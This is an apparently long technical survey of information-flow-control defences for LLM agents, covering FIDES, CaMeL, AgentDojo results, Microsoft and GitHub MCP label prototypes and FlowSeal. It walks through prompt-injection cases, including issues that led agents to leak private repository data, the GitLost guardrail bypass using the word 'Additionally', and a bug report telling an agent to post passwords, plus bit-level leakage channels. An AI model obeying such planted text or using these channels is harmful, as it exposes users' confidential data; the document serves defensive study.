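FIDES applies the test to each part of a result separately, so an email's date might be visible to the planner while its subject and body stay hidden. The context label doesn't change, because everything that would have raised it is now in a variable. An earlier kind of planner hid every tool result, including harmless ones that would have helped the model plan.

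When the planner passes a placeholder to a tool, the software substitutes the real contents just before the tool runs, and those contents keep their own label. The labels show that Ben's name came from Ana's request and the message text came from her inbox, so the policy can require the name to be trusted without requiring the same of the message text.

The stranger's instruction never reaches the planner, so it cannot add a recipient or start another action. It can still spoil the summary, and Costa and colleagues mention an email that tells the isolated model to write an empty one. A stricter policy could also require the message text to be trusted, but then the assistant could not send Ben a summary of any outside email.

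### The isolated model

The software developer Simon Willison proposed this division of labour in 2023 as the dual-LLM pattern. A privileged model has the tools but never reads untrusted data, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes the memory between the two models. The privileged model can handle the contents of that memory only by reference.

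The plain pattern fails when the planner's next step depends on the hidden data. Suppose Ana asks the assistant to check her emails for a meeting request and, if it finds one, add the meeting to her calendar. The planner sees only a placeholder, so it cannot decide whether to call the calendar tool. FIDES lets it open the variable, but this raises the context label to that of the emails.

The other option is to ask the isolated model a question with a restricted answer. The software can use constrained decoding, which lets a model choose only tokens that fit a given format. If the format is yes or no, the isolated model has to produce one or the other, whatever an email tells it to write. Costa and colleagues order the possible formats by how much information they can carry:

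yes/no ⊑ choice from a fixed list ⊑ free text.

FIDES then adds the data's format to the label. A yes/no answer from a stranger's email is labelled (untrusted, yes/no), and a summary of the same email is labelled (untrusted, free text). A policy may let the agent act on the first but not the second.

For the meeting, the planner uses the isolated model to check whether there is a request, then reads the variable holding the answer, "yes". It then has the isolated model extract the date, time and guests into another variable, which it passes to the calendar tool without reading. The email's author has one bit of influence over whether the tool runs but much more over what the tool does, because the author supplied the guest list. The restricted answer protects only the choice of tool, so the policy must also check the arguments to protect the meeting's details.

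Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) built three agents on this idea in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*. The isolated model could return whole numbers, decimals, yes/no answers and choices from a set of options, but no free text. They also capped the length of the lists it could return, since a long enough list of numbers could encode text. In the shopping agent, the isolated model gave each product review two scores from 0 to 10, for how strongly it supported the product and how relevant it was. That allows 121 combinations, or just under seven bits per review. No prompt injection succeeded against any of the three agents.

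A restricted answer can still be false. For example, a fake review can persuade the isolated model to give it a 10. Jacob and colleagues count this as misinformation and leave it out of scope. Kravchenko and colleagues, whose system reads untrusted data in temporary branches of the agent, also acknowledge that a compromised branch can return a false value from the permitted list.

A format that keeps out injected instructions may still let secrets through. A 64-bit integer can't carry an instruction to forward Ana's mail, but it can encode an eight-character password.

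### How much a yes or no reveals

Suppose a company lets the assistant post yes/no answers about the merger memo in Ben's channel, on the grounds that such an answer carries very little. As with the choice of label, an answer with n possible values reveals at most log₂ n bits on average, or one bit for a yes or no. A series of k answers reveals at most:

log₂ n₁ + log₂ n₂ + … + log₂ nₖ bits,

which comes to k bits if every question is yes/no.

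If the memo gives the day next year on which the company will announce the merger, nine well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to find it, since 2⁹ is 512 and a year has 365 days. The first could be "Is it before 1 July?" A lucky question can reveal a secret faster. If Ben has narrowed the target down to ten equally likely companies and someone asks about the right one first, a "yes" gives him the name. That answer gives 3.3 bits of information, although the average for this question is only about 0.47.

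FIDES's labels do not record how much information the answers reveal in total. Joining two yes/no labels gives another yes/no label, so the context has the same label after nine answers as after one, and a policy that accepts the first answer also accepts the ninth. Putting a running total in the label would not work, because labels have to form a lattice, where joining a label with itself changes nothing, whereas two one-bit answers can add up to two bits. The software would need a separate counter for each secret, and would have to keep these counters running across conversations.

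The same arithmetic limits an attacker who controls the data. With k yes/no answers, a malicious email can steer the planner down at most 2ᵏ paths, and the planner would also take each of those paths if the same answers were true.

### What explicit secrecy guarantees

Costa and colleagues show that the labelled loop can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. Take one run of the agent, and let g be the combined effect of its tool calls on the company's stored data. The run satisfies explicit secrecy if, for any two versions of the stored data d₁ and d₂:

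if d₁ and d₂ have the same public data, then g(d₁) and g(d₂) have the same public data.

If the agent copies the merger memo into a public file, it breaks the rule, because a different memo would have produced a different file. If it instead reads the memo and books a meeting room because the memo mentions a deal, the run passes, because the effect g is "book the room", which is the same whatever the memo says. With another memo, the agent might have booked nothing, but that would have been a different run with a different g, and explicit secrecy does not compare the two.

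Explicit secrecy therefore covers explicit flows but not implicit ones. It also doesn't cover timing or the length of network messages, so an observer might guess from a slow reply that the isolated model read a long document. The proof assumes that the language model is deterministic, but models that pick words at random are not deterministic.

Noninterference, Goguen and Meseguer's property, would cover the booking. Costa and colleagues consider it too strict because it would nearly forbid any tool from writing to a public place once any tool has read something secret. The *-property places more or less the same restriction on an untrusted program, which is why Ana's assistant could not post a thank-you to Ben after reading the memo. Costa and colleagues point out that web browsers and TaintDroid, a system that tracks private data on phones, also enforce only explicit secrecy. Explicit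 secrecy lacks the protection against implicit flows that Denning credited to the MITRE rules.

Hiding data recovers part of that protection. A planner that has never seen the memo cannot base a decision on its text, so implicit flows through the planner can come only from what the software lets it see, including opened answers, error messages and the number of placeholders. In one test, a user asked the agent to add Alice to the chat channel with the fewest messages. The software hid the channel names and the text of the messages. The planner requested the messages in each channel and picked the one that returned an empty list. It completed the task without seeing any of the hidden text, but its action revealed which channel was empty. If the hidden items had been emails between the company's lawyers and a bank, their number alone could have been informative.

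### The AgentDojo tests

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in four simulated environments: an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the chat program Slack. It also has 36 goals for an attacker, who plants instructions in data that the agent will read. In the attack the researchers used, the attacker knows which tools the agent has and tells it which ones to call.

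The basic planner without policies, running on GPT-4o, carried out 152 injected instructions. AgentDojo's best existing defence, which asks a model at the start to remove tools the task does not need, let 20 through. FIDES with its policies switched off let 21 through, because the planner could still open a variable and obey what it found. With policies on, no planner carried out any. AgentDojo's scoring still recorded a few successful attacks, but Costa and colleagues examined them by hand and rejected them. In some cases, AgentDojo had counted a call that the policy stopped.

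The zero is partly due to how they assigned the labels. They marked a type of field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so the labels covered every place where an attack could appear. A company has to guess where attacks will come from. FIDES also trusts whatever the user types. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) repeats Willison's warning about this. If someone tricks Ana into pasting a stranger's text into her request, the label is wrong from the start.

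The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when nobody was attacking. OpenAI's o1 was an early model trained to reason before it answers.

| Environment | Basic, no policies (GPT-4o) | Basic, policies on (GPT-4o) | FIDES, policies on (GPT-4o) | Basic, policies on (o1) | FIDES, policies on (o1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 | 48.0 | 64.5 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 | 75.0 | 68.0 |
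| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 | 37.5 | 56.2 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 | 17.1 | 54.3 |

With policies on, hiding data raised task completion by about 8 percentage points on average with GPT-4o and 16 with o1. Travel tasks were the exception, partly because many of them use tools that the policy allows even in an untrusted context, so the policy didn't lower the basic planner's completion rate. GPT-4o also repeatedly mixed up the names of its variables, a mistake o1 made less often.

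Better models cannot remove every failure. In about 43% of the banking and Slack tasks, the right action depends on what the data contains. For instance, a user may ask the agent to pay the bill in a certain file. The planner has to open the file to find out whom to pay. This makes its context untrusted, so the policy blocks the payment. Blocking it is correct under the policy, because comparing labels cannot distinguish a genuine bill from a forged one.

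One agent passed a task because it did not read the hidden data. The user had asked it to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent could see the transactions' amounts and dates but not their descriptions, so it judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password while its context was still trusted.

### Results with later models

GPT-4o and o1 date from 2024, so these completion rates are now history. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) ran FIDES again on newer models in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, a paper that shares several authors with the original. They argued that the earlier comparison had been unfair to FIDES. A real product without labels asks a person to approve each consequential action, whereas the unprotected planner in the benchmark simply went ahead. They therefore counted how many tasks an agent could finish with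 no approvals at all. Their own agent, Prudentia, is a version of FIDES that tells the planner about the labels and policies. These are the results with GPT-5:

| Agent | Tasks completed with no approvals | Tasks completed with unlimited approvals | Approvals needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, a person approves every consequential action | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Basic, a person approves actions that fail the label check | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
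| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

The approval counts are totals over the tasks each agent completed, averaged over repeated runs. FIDES needed about as many approvals as the basic planner with labels, partly because it completed more tasks. Prudentia needed far fewer because its planner had to justify opening a variable before doing so, and could ask the user to vouch once for a piece of data. If a trustworthy email lists ten errands, vouching for the email replaces ten separate approvals.

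Planning around labels takes more computation. On GPT-4o, depending on the environment, a task cost 0.4 to 1.1 US cents with the basic labelled planner, 1.5 to 3.3 cents with FIDES, and 3.9 to 6.3 cents with Prudentia, though Kolluri and colleagues had not tried to reduce the cost.

Agents complete far fewer tasks when data is labelled but not hidden from the model that plans. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that AgentDojo's own GPT-4o agent completed 33.2% of tasks under the FIDES policy, against 62.5% under a policy based on where each piece of data came from. Security was almost equal, with 0.6% of attacks succeeding under the FIDES policy and 0.9% under the other.

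AgentDojo's attacks have stopped working on strong models. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026), Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, GPT 5.4 and Sonnet 5 resisted all 105 of the benchmark's Slack attacks even without policies. A zero attack success rate on AgentDojo therefore no longer shows that a defence works. For a harder test, Zhou and colleagues altered their own system, Elba, to force any part of the agent that read an injected instruction to obey it. Up to 42% of the attacks then succeeded without policies, depending on the model, but none of 735 attempts succeeded on any of the four models with policies on.

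Forcing the model to obey is a fair test of such a system, because its security is not supposed to depend on the model's judgement. Narisetty and colleagues note that FIDES and similar systems have mostly been tested on fixed lists of attacks. Twelve defences that relied on the model or on detecting malicious text had done well on such lists, but most then failed more than 90% of the time against attackers who adapted to them. Cleverer wording should help less against a check on labels, so an attacker would do better to look for data with the wrong label or a tool whose policy is too loose.

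### The tests hid untrusted data, not secrets

Costa and colleagues designed the variables to hide anything that would raise either half of the context label. In the tests, however, the software created them only when the integrity label would change, so a document that was secret but trusted went directly into the context. Prudentia's variables also hide only untrusted data. The experiments therefore provide considerable evidence about prompt injection but very little about whether an agent can do useful work when its planner cannot see secret data. Costa and colleagues also did not test restricted answers, because most AgentDojo tasks did not need them.

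The policies in the tests were also lenient about secrecy. They allowed emails, chat messages, calendar entries and additions to files if the recipients were cleared for the contents *or* if the planner's context was trusted. This is a form of robust declassification, which presumes that a release decided in a trusted context is intentional. Sharing a file or posting a web page required only a trusted context, and the software did not check the readers. Only the tool for adding guests to a calendar entry had to meet both conditions. Under these policies, Ana's assistant could have posted the merger memo in Ben's channel by mistake, as long as no stranger's text had reached the planner. Bell–LaPadula blocks such a post whether it results from an attack or a mistake.

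By default, FIDES treats the user's messages as trusted and public. If Ana types "Summarise the risks of the Heron merger", her request starts with the lowest confidentiality label unless the company has set a higher one.

The full design could help with the pay-rise question. Suppose the software hides secrets too, the planner starts at Internal {}, and the search returns the handbook, the pay review and the merger memo. The planner reads the handbook and sees placeholders for the other two. It sends the pay review to the isolated model with a request for the date, and receives a variable labelled Confidential {HR}, which it may post in the channel. No model involved in writing the answer has read the memo, so nothing in the answer can have come from it and there is no influence to estimate. The planner's own label has not risen, so it can then thank Ben. If Ana asks whether anything could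 delay the rises, the isolated model can answer from the memo, and the software can show her that answer privately.

The planner still has to choose which placeholder to pass on. If it gives the isolated model both documents, the answer is labelled Secret {Merger, HR} and the monitor blocks the post. Titles would help the planner choose, but they may be secret too. The planner could instead have the isolated model check whether the pay review mentions a date, then open the yes/no answer. Even under the strictest reading, that raises the context's label only to Confidential {HR}, which the channel can still receive.

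Follow-up questions are awkward too, because the answer Ana received is not in the planner's context. If she asks whether the date falls before the board meeting, the planner has to send the hidden answer back to the isolated model along with the board's calendar. GPT-4o had trouble with much simpler uses of variables. Newer models would probably do better, but the published tests did not measure this.

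### CaMeL: a plan made before any data arrives

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), uses the same two kinds of model but does all its planning at the start. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, the privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a program for the whole task in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. When the program needs something from an email or a document, the isolated model extracts it, and the interpreter stores it with a record of where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks those records against the tool's policy and allows or denies the call.

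According to Kolluri and colleagues, the main difference between CaMeL and FIDES is that CaMeL's planner cannot change its plan in response to what the tools return, whereas FIDES's planner may open a variable and accept the restrictions that follow. This makes CaMeL harder to steer, but it cannot handle a request such as "do the tasks on my to-do list", because its planner would have to know the tasks before reading the list.

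A fixed plan does not make the data safe. If Ana asks for a summary of her calendar and the program emails it to a colleague, an injection in a calendar entry can still change the email's contents. CaMeL records the data's sources and readers to catch such cases when the contents matter. These records can also express rules that a comparison of labels cannot, such as requiring a bank account number to come from the company's own supplier list. As *SPA* points out, security then depends on somebody writing a correct policy for every tool.

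Narisetty and colleagues report that in CaMeL's original results, using OpenAI's o3, it completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used nearly three times as many tokens. Zhou and colleagues got much lower figures on the 21 Slack tasks without an attack. Across their four models, CaMeL completed 4 to 6 tasks with its policies on and 13 to 17 with them off, while Elba completed 8 to 10 with its policies on and 14 to 18 with them off. The sample is small, with one attempt per task, but most of CaMeL's loss seems to have come from its policies, and little from planning in advance. Elba's policies reduced its score less, possibly because its agents can read some data before choosing their next step, and can delegate risky reading to sub-agents that keep their tools under their own labels. Elba took about three times as long to run.

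Writing the plan first makes implicit flows easier to check, since every branch is visible before the program starts. For example, SPA would reject a plan that checks whether a secret memo mentions a deal and books a public meeting room only if it does. Turning on SPA's label checks reduced the share of AgentDojo tasks completed from 53.0% to 29.0%. Most of the rejected plans had passed untrusted data to a tool that required trusted data, so the drop is weak evidence of how much protecting secrets from implicit flows reduces task completion.

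CaMeL's use of Python makes such checking harder. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticises Python for features that let a program change course without an obvious branch, such as exceptions, which interrupt a program when an error occurs. If a program stops with an error whenever a secret field is empty, anyone who notices the missing result learns that the field was empty. CaMeL's designers also demonstrated side channels in their own system.

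To answer Ana's question about pay, CaMeL's planner would have to write its program before seeing any search results, so it could not know that they would include a merger memo. A simple program would pass all the results to the isolated model, and the memo's label would then prevent the answer from being posted in the channel. A more careful program would first discard any result that the channel's members may not read, then extract the date.

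## Passing labels between tools: the Microsoft and GitHub prototypes of 2026

FIDES and CaMeL keep their labels inside one program. In practice, an assistant gets email from one service, files from another and chat messages from a third, and different companies may run them. If the email service records who may read a message but sends only the text, the assistant has no label to check before posting that text to a chat channel. In 2026, Microsoft and GitHub built prototypes that send the label with the data.

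### Where the label travels

The prototypes use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI assistants to data and tools. Anthropic introduced it in November 2024, according to O'Reilly. A service runs an MCP server that lists its tools, and any assistant that supports the protocol can call them without a custom connector. AI Engineer's *MCP* explains that the application running the model, called the host or client, decides how the results reach the model. The client can therefore hold the context label and act as the reference monitor.

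MCP messages have a field named _meta for information that the protocol does not define. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, from June 2026, describes how the prototypes put labels there. The labels have the same two parts as in FIDES, except that the confidentiality part can be a word such as "public" instead of a set of readers.

The client runs much the same loop as FIDES, but the labels now travel in the messages. The server returns a result with its label in _meta, and the client joins that label to the context label. When the model requests another tool, the client attaches the context label to the call, and ordinary code allows the call, refuses it or asks a person. If the tool runs, it can use the labels on its arguments to label its own result.

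A label can cover a whole call or one part of it. Microsoft's sample call, which posts a message to a Teams channel, is untrusted and public as a whole, but the message text is trusted and only two users may read it. Any part without its own label takes the label of whatever contains it. A client that keeps documents in variables, as FIDES does, can use labels on individual parts to label a message according to the documents that went into it. A simpler client gives every part the context label.

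The server can also use _meta to publish a policy for each tool. The prototypes use Rego, a language for access rules, for these policies. A policy can look up facts when it is evaluated, such as a channel's current members. The channel therefore doesn't need a fixed clearance in advance, although someone who joins the next day can still read the post.

### Alex, Priya and Marco

Microsoft illustrates the join with an inbox. Alex asks an agent to deal with his unanswered emails. One is from Priya and contains a preview of the quarterly sales figures. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures but may not see them yet. Once the agent has read both emails, anything it writes has the readers:

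{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}.

The agent therefore cannot reply to Marco without asking Alex. This example has no attacker, but an agent trying to be helpful might still give Marco the numbers.

If Priya had copied Marco on her email, he would already have the figures, and the result would be:

{Alex, Priya, Marco} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex, Marco}.

The agent could then answer Marco by itself. The label comes from the email's address list, so nobody has to edit a policy to get the different outcome.

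| Reply to | Marco not copied | Marco copied |
|---|---|---|
| Marco | Ask Alex | Send |
| Priya | Ask Alex | Ask Alex |

In the bottom row, the agent cannot thank Priya for her figures without asking, because it has also read Marco's message, which she has not seen. A full inbox makes this worse. Suppose 20 people have each written to Alex alone. An agent that answers the emails one by one can send the first reply without approval, but reading the second email reduces the permitted readers to {Alex}, so the other 19 replies all need his approval. An agent that reads the whole inbox first needs approval for all 20. Starting a fresh context for each email would avoid this, as long as no reply depends on another person's message.

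### The rule for posting to a channel

Microsoft also published the Rego policy for the tool that posts to a Teams channel. It first checks the integrity label of the call as a whole. If the call is trusted, the post goes ahead. Otherwise, the policy fetches the list of members and works out:

missing = members of the channel − permitted readers of the message.

If nobody is missing, the post goes ahead. Otherwise, the client asks a person whether to proceed and lists the ID of each user who would gain access.

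The code ends with an outright refusal that should almost never take effect, because the condition for asking a person to approve a post is that the number of missing users is zero or more, which is true of any list. The refusal can apply only if an earlier step yields nothing, for example because the server failed to return the members. In normal use, a person can approve any post.

The order of the checks matters more. In the table, Ana's assistant tries to post in the channel she shares with Ben. The company's documents count as trusted, but an email a supplier sent to both Ana and Ben does not.

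| What the assistant has read | Call trusted? | Ana's colleagues who may read the post | Published rule | *-property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay review | Yes | Ben | Allow | Allow |
| Pay review and supplier's email | No | Ben | Allow | Allow |
| Merger memo and supplier's email | No | None | Ask a person | Refuse |
| Merger memo | Yes | Dev | Allow | Refuse |

In the last row, the memo goes to Ben, who is not cleared for it, because the rule stops before comparing readers. The memo is safer when the context also contains the supplier's email.

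The policy is meant to enforce robust declassification, the principle that nobody who controls untrusted data should be able to cause a declassification. The lenient policies in the FIDES tests were based on the same principle. Posting the memo to Ben is a declassification because it widens the memo's set of readers. If the context is trusted, no outsider's text has reached the model, so a prompt injection cannot have caused the post, and the rule allows it on the presumption that the user wanted it. People often send messages to tell others something new, so if Ana is entitled to tell Ben about the merger and asks the assistant to do it, a prompt to confirm that Ben may know is a nuisance.

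But the rule does not check whether the post is what Ana asked for. She might want only the date of the pay rises, and the assistant might add the memo's warning about the merger or confuse two channels with similar names. Everything in the context is trusted in both cases, so the post goes out. Microsoft warns designers that a model's mistake or an attacker's injection can trigger anything an agent can do for its user, but the first branch of the rule deals only with the attacker.

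The same branch would also remove Alex's protection in the email example. If the policy for sending email began with that branch, and the company labelled all internal email as trusted, the agent could send Priya's figures to Marco without asking. Protecting Alex therefore requires either a stricter email policy or treating Marco's message as untrusted.

### The public issue and the private repository

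The GitHub prototype responds to an attack that Invariant Labs, a security company in Zurich, demonstrated in 2025. GitHub stores software projects in public or private repositories, and anyone can report a problem in a public one by opening an "issue". heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* describes how an issue led an agent to disclose private information about a project's maintainer. The agent could access private repositories because it was acting for someone who could. According to DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*, the researchers found no bug in GitHub's server and blamed the architecture. Developers could stop the attack by checking each action, but the researchers suspected that many had chosen "always allow".

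In Microsoft's version, a stranger's issue asks for information from a company's private repository to be added as a comment. The labels change as follows:

| Agent's step | Label of the data | Context label afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the public issue | Untrusted, public | Untrusted, public |
| Reads the private repository | Trusted, private | Untrusted, private |
| Tries to comment on the public issue | Untrusted, private | Policy stops the comment |

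The policy still lets the agent read the private repository on the stranger's instructions, but prevents it from publishing afterwards. An agent that works only on public repositories, or only on private ones, never has this combination of labels and can finish without interruption. As described, the policy has the same weakness as the Teams rule, because an agent with a trusted, private context could still publish private code by mistake.

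Microsoft describes everything from a private repository as trusted, which assumes that nobody with access pastes in text from outside. A support engineer who copies a customer's complaint into a private issue breaks that assumption. GitHub's server code, however, labels issues untrusted even in private repositories. When a search covers several repositories and one of them is private, the server labels the whole result private, because the items will be together in the model's context.

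The same kind of leak occurred again in July 2026 in GitHub Agentic Workflows, which lets a project run an agent automatically in response to events in a repository. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) describes GitLost, an exploit found by Noma Security. The vulnerable workflow started when someone assigned an issue. It read the issue's title and text, could post a comment in reply, and could read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones. An outsider only had to open an issue and wait for the agent to publish the contents of a restricted file. The researchers got past GitHub's guardrails by introducing the request with the word "Additionally", a change in wording that would not affect a comparison of labels.

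Agentic Workflows did have labels. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* sets out its rules, in which each label is a set of tags, such as one that names a private repository:

read allowed if secrecy(item) ⊆ secrecy(agent) and integrity(item) ⊇ the agent's minimum
write allowed if secrecy(agent) ⊆ secrecy(destination) and integrity(agent) ⊇ integrity(destination).

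The secrecy conditions are Bell–LaPadula's two properties, and the integrity conditions are Biba's. In June, the software enforced only the integrity conditions. It recorded secrecy tags but did not use them to block anything, and GitHub Next acknowledged that the software could not prevent leaks from one repository to another. Enforcing the secrecy condition on writing would have stopped GitLost.

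The integrity half could have helped if the workflow had been set to ignore the attacker's issue. A project's owner chooses the lowest integrity level an agent may see. Merged code ranks highest, followed by content from the project's members, other contributors, and people with no history there. An agent that sorts incoming bug reports has to read strangers' issues, so its owner has reason to choose a low level. Owners can also let maintainers raise an issue to the members' level with a thumbs-up. A maintainer who gives a useful bug report a thumbs-up may also be vouching for an instruction hidden at the bottom of it.

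By mid-July, developers were working on a setting called private-to-public-flows, which lets a workflow's owner exempt some or all tools from a restriction on moving private data to public places. A strict mode rejects the exemption for all tools. This suggests that GitHub was moving towards enforcing the secrecy half too.

### What developers can switch on

None of this protects anyone by default.

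| Component | What it does with labels | Status in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub's MCP server | Attaches a label to tool results | Optional, on request from the client |
| GitHub Copilot CLI | Keeps a context label and checks some calls | Experimental, off by default |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Joins labels, hides untrusted text and checks calls | Experimental, Python only |
| Microsoft's labelling gateway | Adds labels and policies to servers that lack them | Open-source prototype |
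| The MCP standard | Has no agreed labels | Proposal in draft |

GitHub Copilot CLI is a command-line coding assistant. With the experimental setting on, it attaches its context label to every call, but it enforces policies only for selected tools on GitHub's own MCP server. Microsoft says it does not yet support enforcement on other MCP servers, so a developer who also connects a chat service cannot rely on it to stop private code from reaching that service.

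Agent Framework is a toolkit for building agents. It has included FIDES since version 1.3.0, which Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced on 20 May. A developer can state whether each tool may run in an untrusted context, and the highest confidentiality level it may receive. Microsoft's example is an agent that sorts bug reports. A stranger's report tells it to read a file of passwords and post them as a comment. With the model allowed to see the report, the steps are:

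1. The report enters the context, which becomes untrusted but stays public.
2. The model obeys and reads the password file, so the context becomes private.
3. The model tries to post the comment, but that tool accepts only public data, so the framework stops the call.

If the report had told the agent to overwrite a file instead, the framework would have blocked the call because the file-writing tool does not accept an untrusted context. The comment tool in the example has no such restriction, so a stranger can still make the agent post any comment until the agent reads something private.

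Agent Framework checks confidentiality even in trusted contexts, so it would catch a mistake that the Teams rule lets through. The published Teams rule checks who the readers are, but only when the context is untrusted. However, Agent Framework has only three levels of confidentiality (public, private and user identity) and no categories or reader sets, so its check cannot distinguish between readers such as Ben and Dev. Ana's company would have to label both the pay review and the merger memo as private, and a tool allowed to post private data in Ben's channel could post either.

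By default, the framework also hides untrusted text from the main model, but secret text from a trusted source still reaches that model, as in the FIDES experiments.

MCP became stateless on 28 July, the main change to the protocol since June. The new version removes sessions, so a server can no longer use them to track what an agent has read. This suits a design in which the client holds the context label and sends it with every call. GitHub (2026) said that its server already supported the new version.

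The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standard does not yet include labels. GitHub and OpenAI wrote the leading proposal, SEP-1913, after finding gaps when they ran MCP in their own products. MCP's *SEP-1862* (2025) describes what the proposal would add, including marks for private and sensitive results, separate marks for the items in a list, and rules for keeping those marks as data moves through an agent's session. The proposal was a draft in March 2026 and remained one in July, when MCP listed it among the interests of two working groups. Microsoft plans to submit its own proposal for labels and policies.

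Until the standard includes labels, an ordinary client will ignore them, because it does not act on _meta entries it does not recognise (Model Context Protocol, 2026). GitHub's server could mark a file private, and such a client would still let the model paste it into a public comment.

### Who assigns the labels

A tool's developer usually knows best where its data comes from. In Agent Framework, the developer who writes the tool for reading issues marks each issue as untrusted, and as public or private according to its repository. For a server without labels, someone has to configure Microsoft's gateway for each tool by describing the format of the results, writing a function that computes their labels, and writing or choosing a policy. IBM Research notes that such systems typically rely on labels that people write by hand.

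Mistakes in that code are hard to notice because the monitor compares a wrong label the same way it compares a right one. Kravchenko and colleagues, whose labels also combine a reader set with a trust level, let a tool work out a label while it runs. They warn that an overly permissive label can let through a call that a fixed, cautious label would have stopped.

Microsoft suggests a shortcut based on four hints that MCP servers can already give about each tool, such as whether it only reads data and whether it deals with the outside world. A client could always allow a tool that only reads data and stays inside the company. It could allow a web search only if every argument is public, and ask a person before any destructive action. It could also infer labels, treating results from the outside world as untrusted and results that required a login as private.

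But those hints come from the server, and according to the Model Context Protocol, a server can describe a tool as read-only and then delete the user's files. Clients are supposed to distrust the hints unless they have reason to trust the server. They have to treat labels and policies with the same caution, since a dishonest server could publish a policy that allows everything. Calling such a server already gives its operator whatever the arguments contain, so the client also needs its own rule about what it may send there.

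Many tools will have no label. Under MCP's defaults, a client should assume that a tool without hints may destroy data and reach the outside world, but clients differ in how strictly they follow this. In the May announcement, Microsoft said that Agent Framework treats an unlabeled tool as trusted and public, and asked developers whether the default should be stricter. Microsoft's later documentation gives the default as untrusted and public, and describes this as failing closed.

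The default labels are safe only for integrity. If a developer forgets to label a tool that looks up salaries, the software treats its results as untrusted and keeps them from influencing calls to tools that refuse untrusted data. But it also treats the salaries as public, so the agent may post them anywhere. Under Bell–LaPadula, the safe assumption is that unlabelled data is secret. Developers can change the default to private, but then even an unlabelled weather forecast makes the context private, and the agent can no longer comment on a public issue.

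## Deciding when a label may be lowered

In Microsoft's prototype for Teams, a person can declassify a post by approving it when the labels would otherwise block it. Without declassification, label creep steadily reduces what an assistant can do, but the Bell–LaPadula rules do not specify who may lower a label or on what grounds.

### System Z and the missing rule

*Reasoning About Security Models* (McLean, 1987) describes an imaginary System Z with a single operation. When a program asks for any kind of access to any file, the system lowers every program and every file to the lowest level, adds the necessary permission, and grants the access. All the labels are then equal, so every access satisfies both Bell–LaPadula properties and everyone can read everything.

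McLean had already criticized Bell and LaPadula's theorem in 1985, in *A Comment on the "Basic Security Theorem" of Bell and LaPadula*. McLean reversed the *-property, so that programs could copy secret files into unclassified ones, and proved the same theorem for the reversed property. The proof is by induction, so it works for any property that no step breaks, whether or not the property protects anything.

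Banning all relabelling would rule out System Z, but it would also rule out one of the rules Bell and LaPadula wrote for Multics, which changes a file's level. McLean thought such a ban too restrictive to be practical and proposed a test for each step instead. A step may change labels or grant an access, but not both, and a change of label must leave every open access legal. System Z fails this test because it changes labels and grants an access in the same step.

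McLean's test is still weak. Suppose a machine lowers the label of a file that nobody has open, then lets an uncleared user with ordinary file permission read it. Both steps pass the test. Similarly, an assistant with a relabelling tool that was refused permission to post the memo could lower the memo's label and try again. The test controls the order of the steps, but a company also needs a rule about who may lower a label.

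### Trusted subjects and guards

Bell and LaPadula made an exception for trusted subjects. The *-property applies only to a chosen list of subjects, and any subject left off the list is trusted. A trusted program may read a Secret file and write an unclassified one. The theorem holds however short the list is, even if the list is empty and the *-property forbids nothing. Security therefore depends on how well someone has examined the trusted programs.

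Military networks often put this trust in a guard, a computer that sits between a more secret network and a less secret one. Messages can travel up automatically, but a message travelling down waits until a reviewer with authority to release it has read it. Software can check rigid formats, such as position reports, by itself, but free text usually needs a human reviewer.

A guard would help with the assistant's sentence, "The rises take effect on 1 April, though the date may change." Someone on the merger team would read it and either release it or strike out the second half. The reviewer would only have to decide whether Ben may read those words, not whether they came from the merger memo. But a reviewer cannot see a message hidden in the choice of words, and a heavily used assistant may produce drafts faster than anyone can read them.

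### FlowSeal: a language model as the guard

In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) use a second language model for most of the guard's tasks. Their system, FlowSeal, protects a personal assistant that holds someone's private records and communicates with outsiders who want them. In the main example, a man's former wife tries to get his diagnosis from an assistant that knows it.

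FlowSeal has three security classes. Outside destinations are at the bottom, the assistant's working memory is in the middle, and protected records are at the top. A write of content c to destination d may go ahead only if:

label(c) ⊑ label(d), or checker(c, d) = SAFE,

where ⊑ means "is no higher than". The middle class does little work. Under the system's own join rule, the working memory rises to the top class as soon as the assistant reads a protected record, so in effect there are two classes.

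The design has a cooperative layer and a mandatory one. The cooperative layer consists of instructions to the assistant and four functions it may call. They list the protected records without their contents, identify the records that a draft draws on, ask the owner for consent, and check a draft or return a cleaned version. An assistant that has been fooled may never call them. The mandatory layer is ordinary code that intercepts every call to a tool that writes or shares something:

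1. If the recipient is on a trusted list, the code sends the message. If the recipient is on a blocked list, it refuses.
2. For anyone else, it collects the protected records that the recipient has no permission to see. If there are none, it sends the message.
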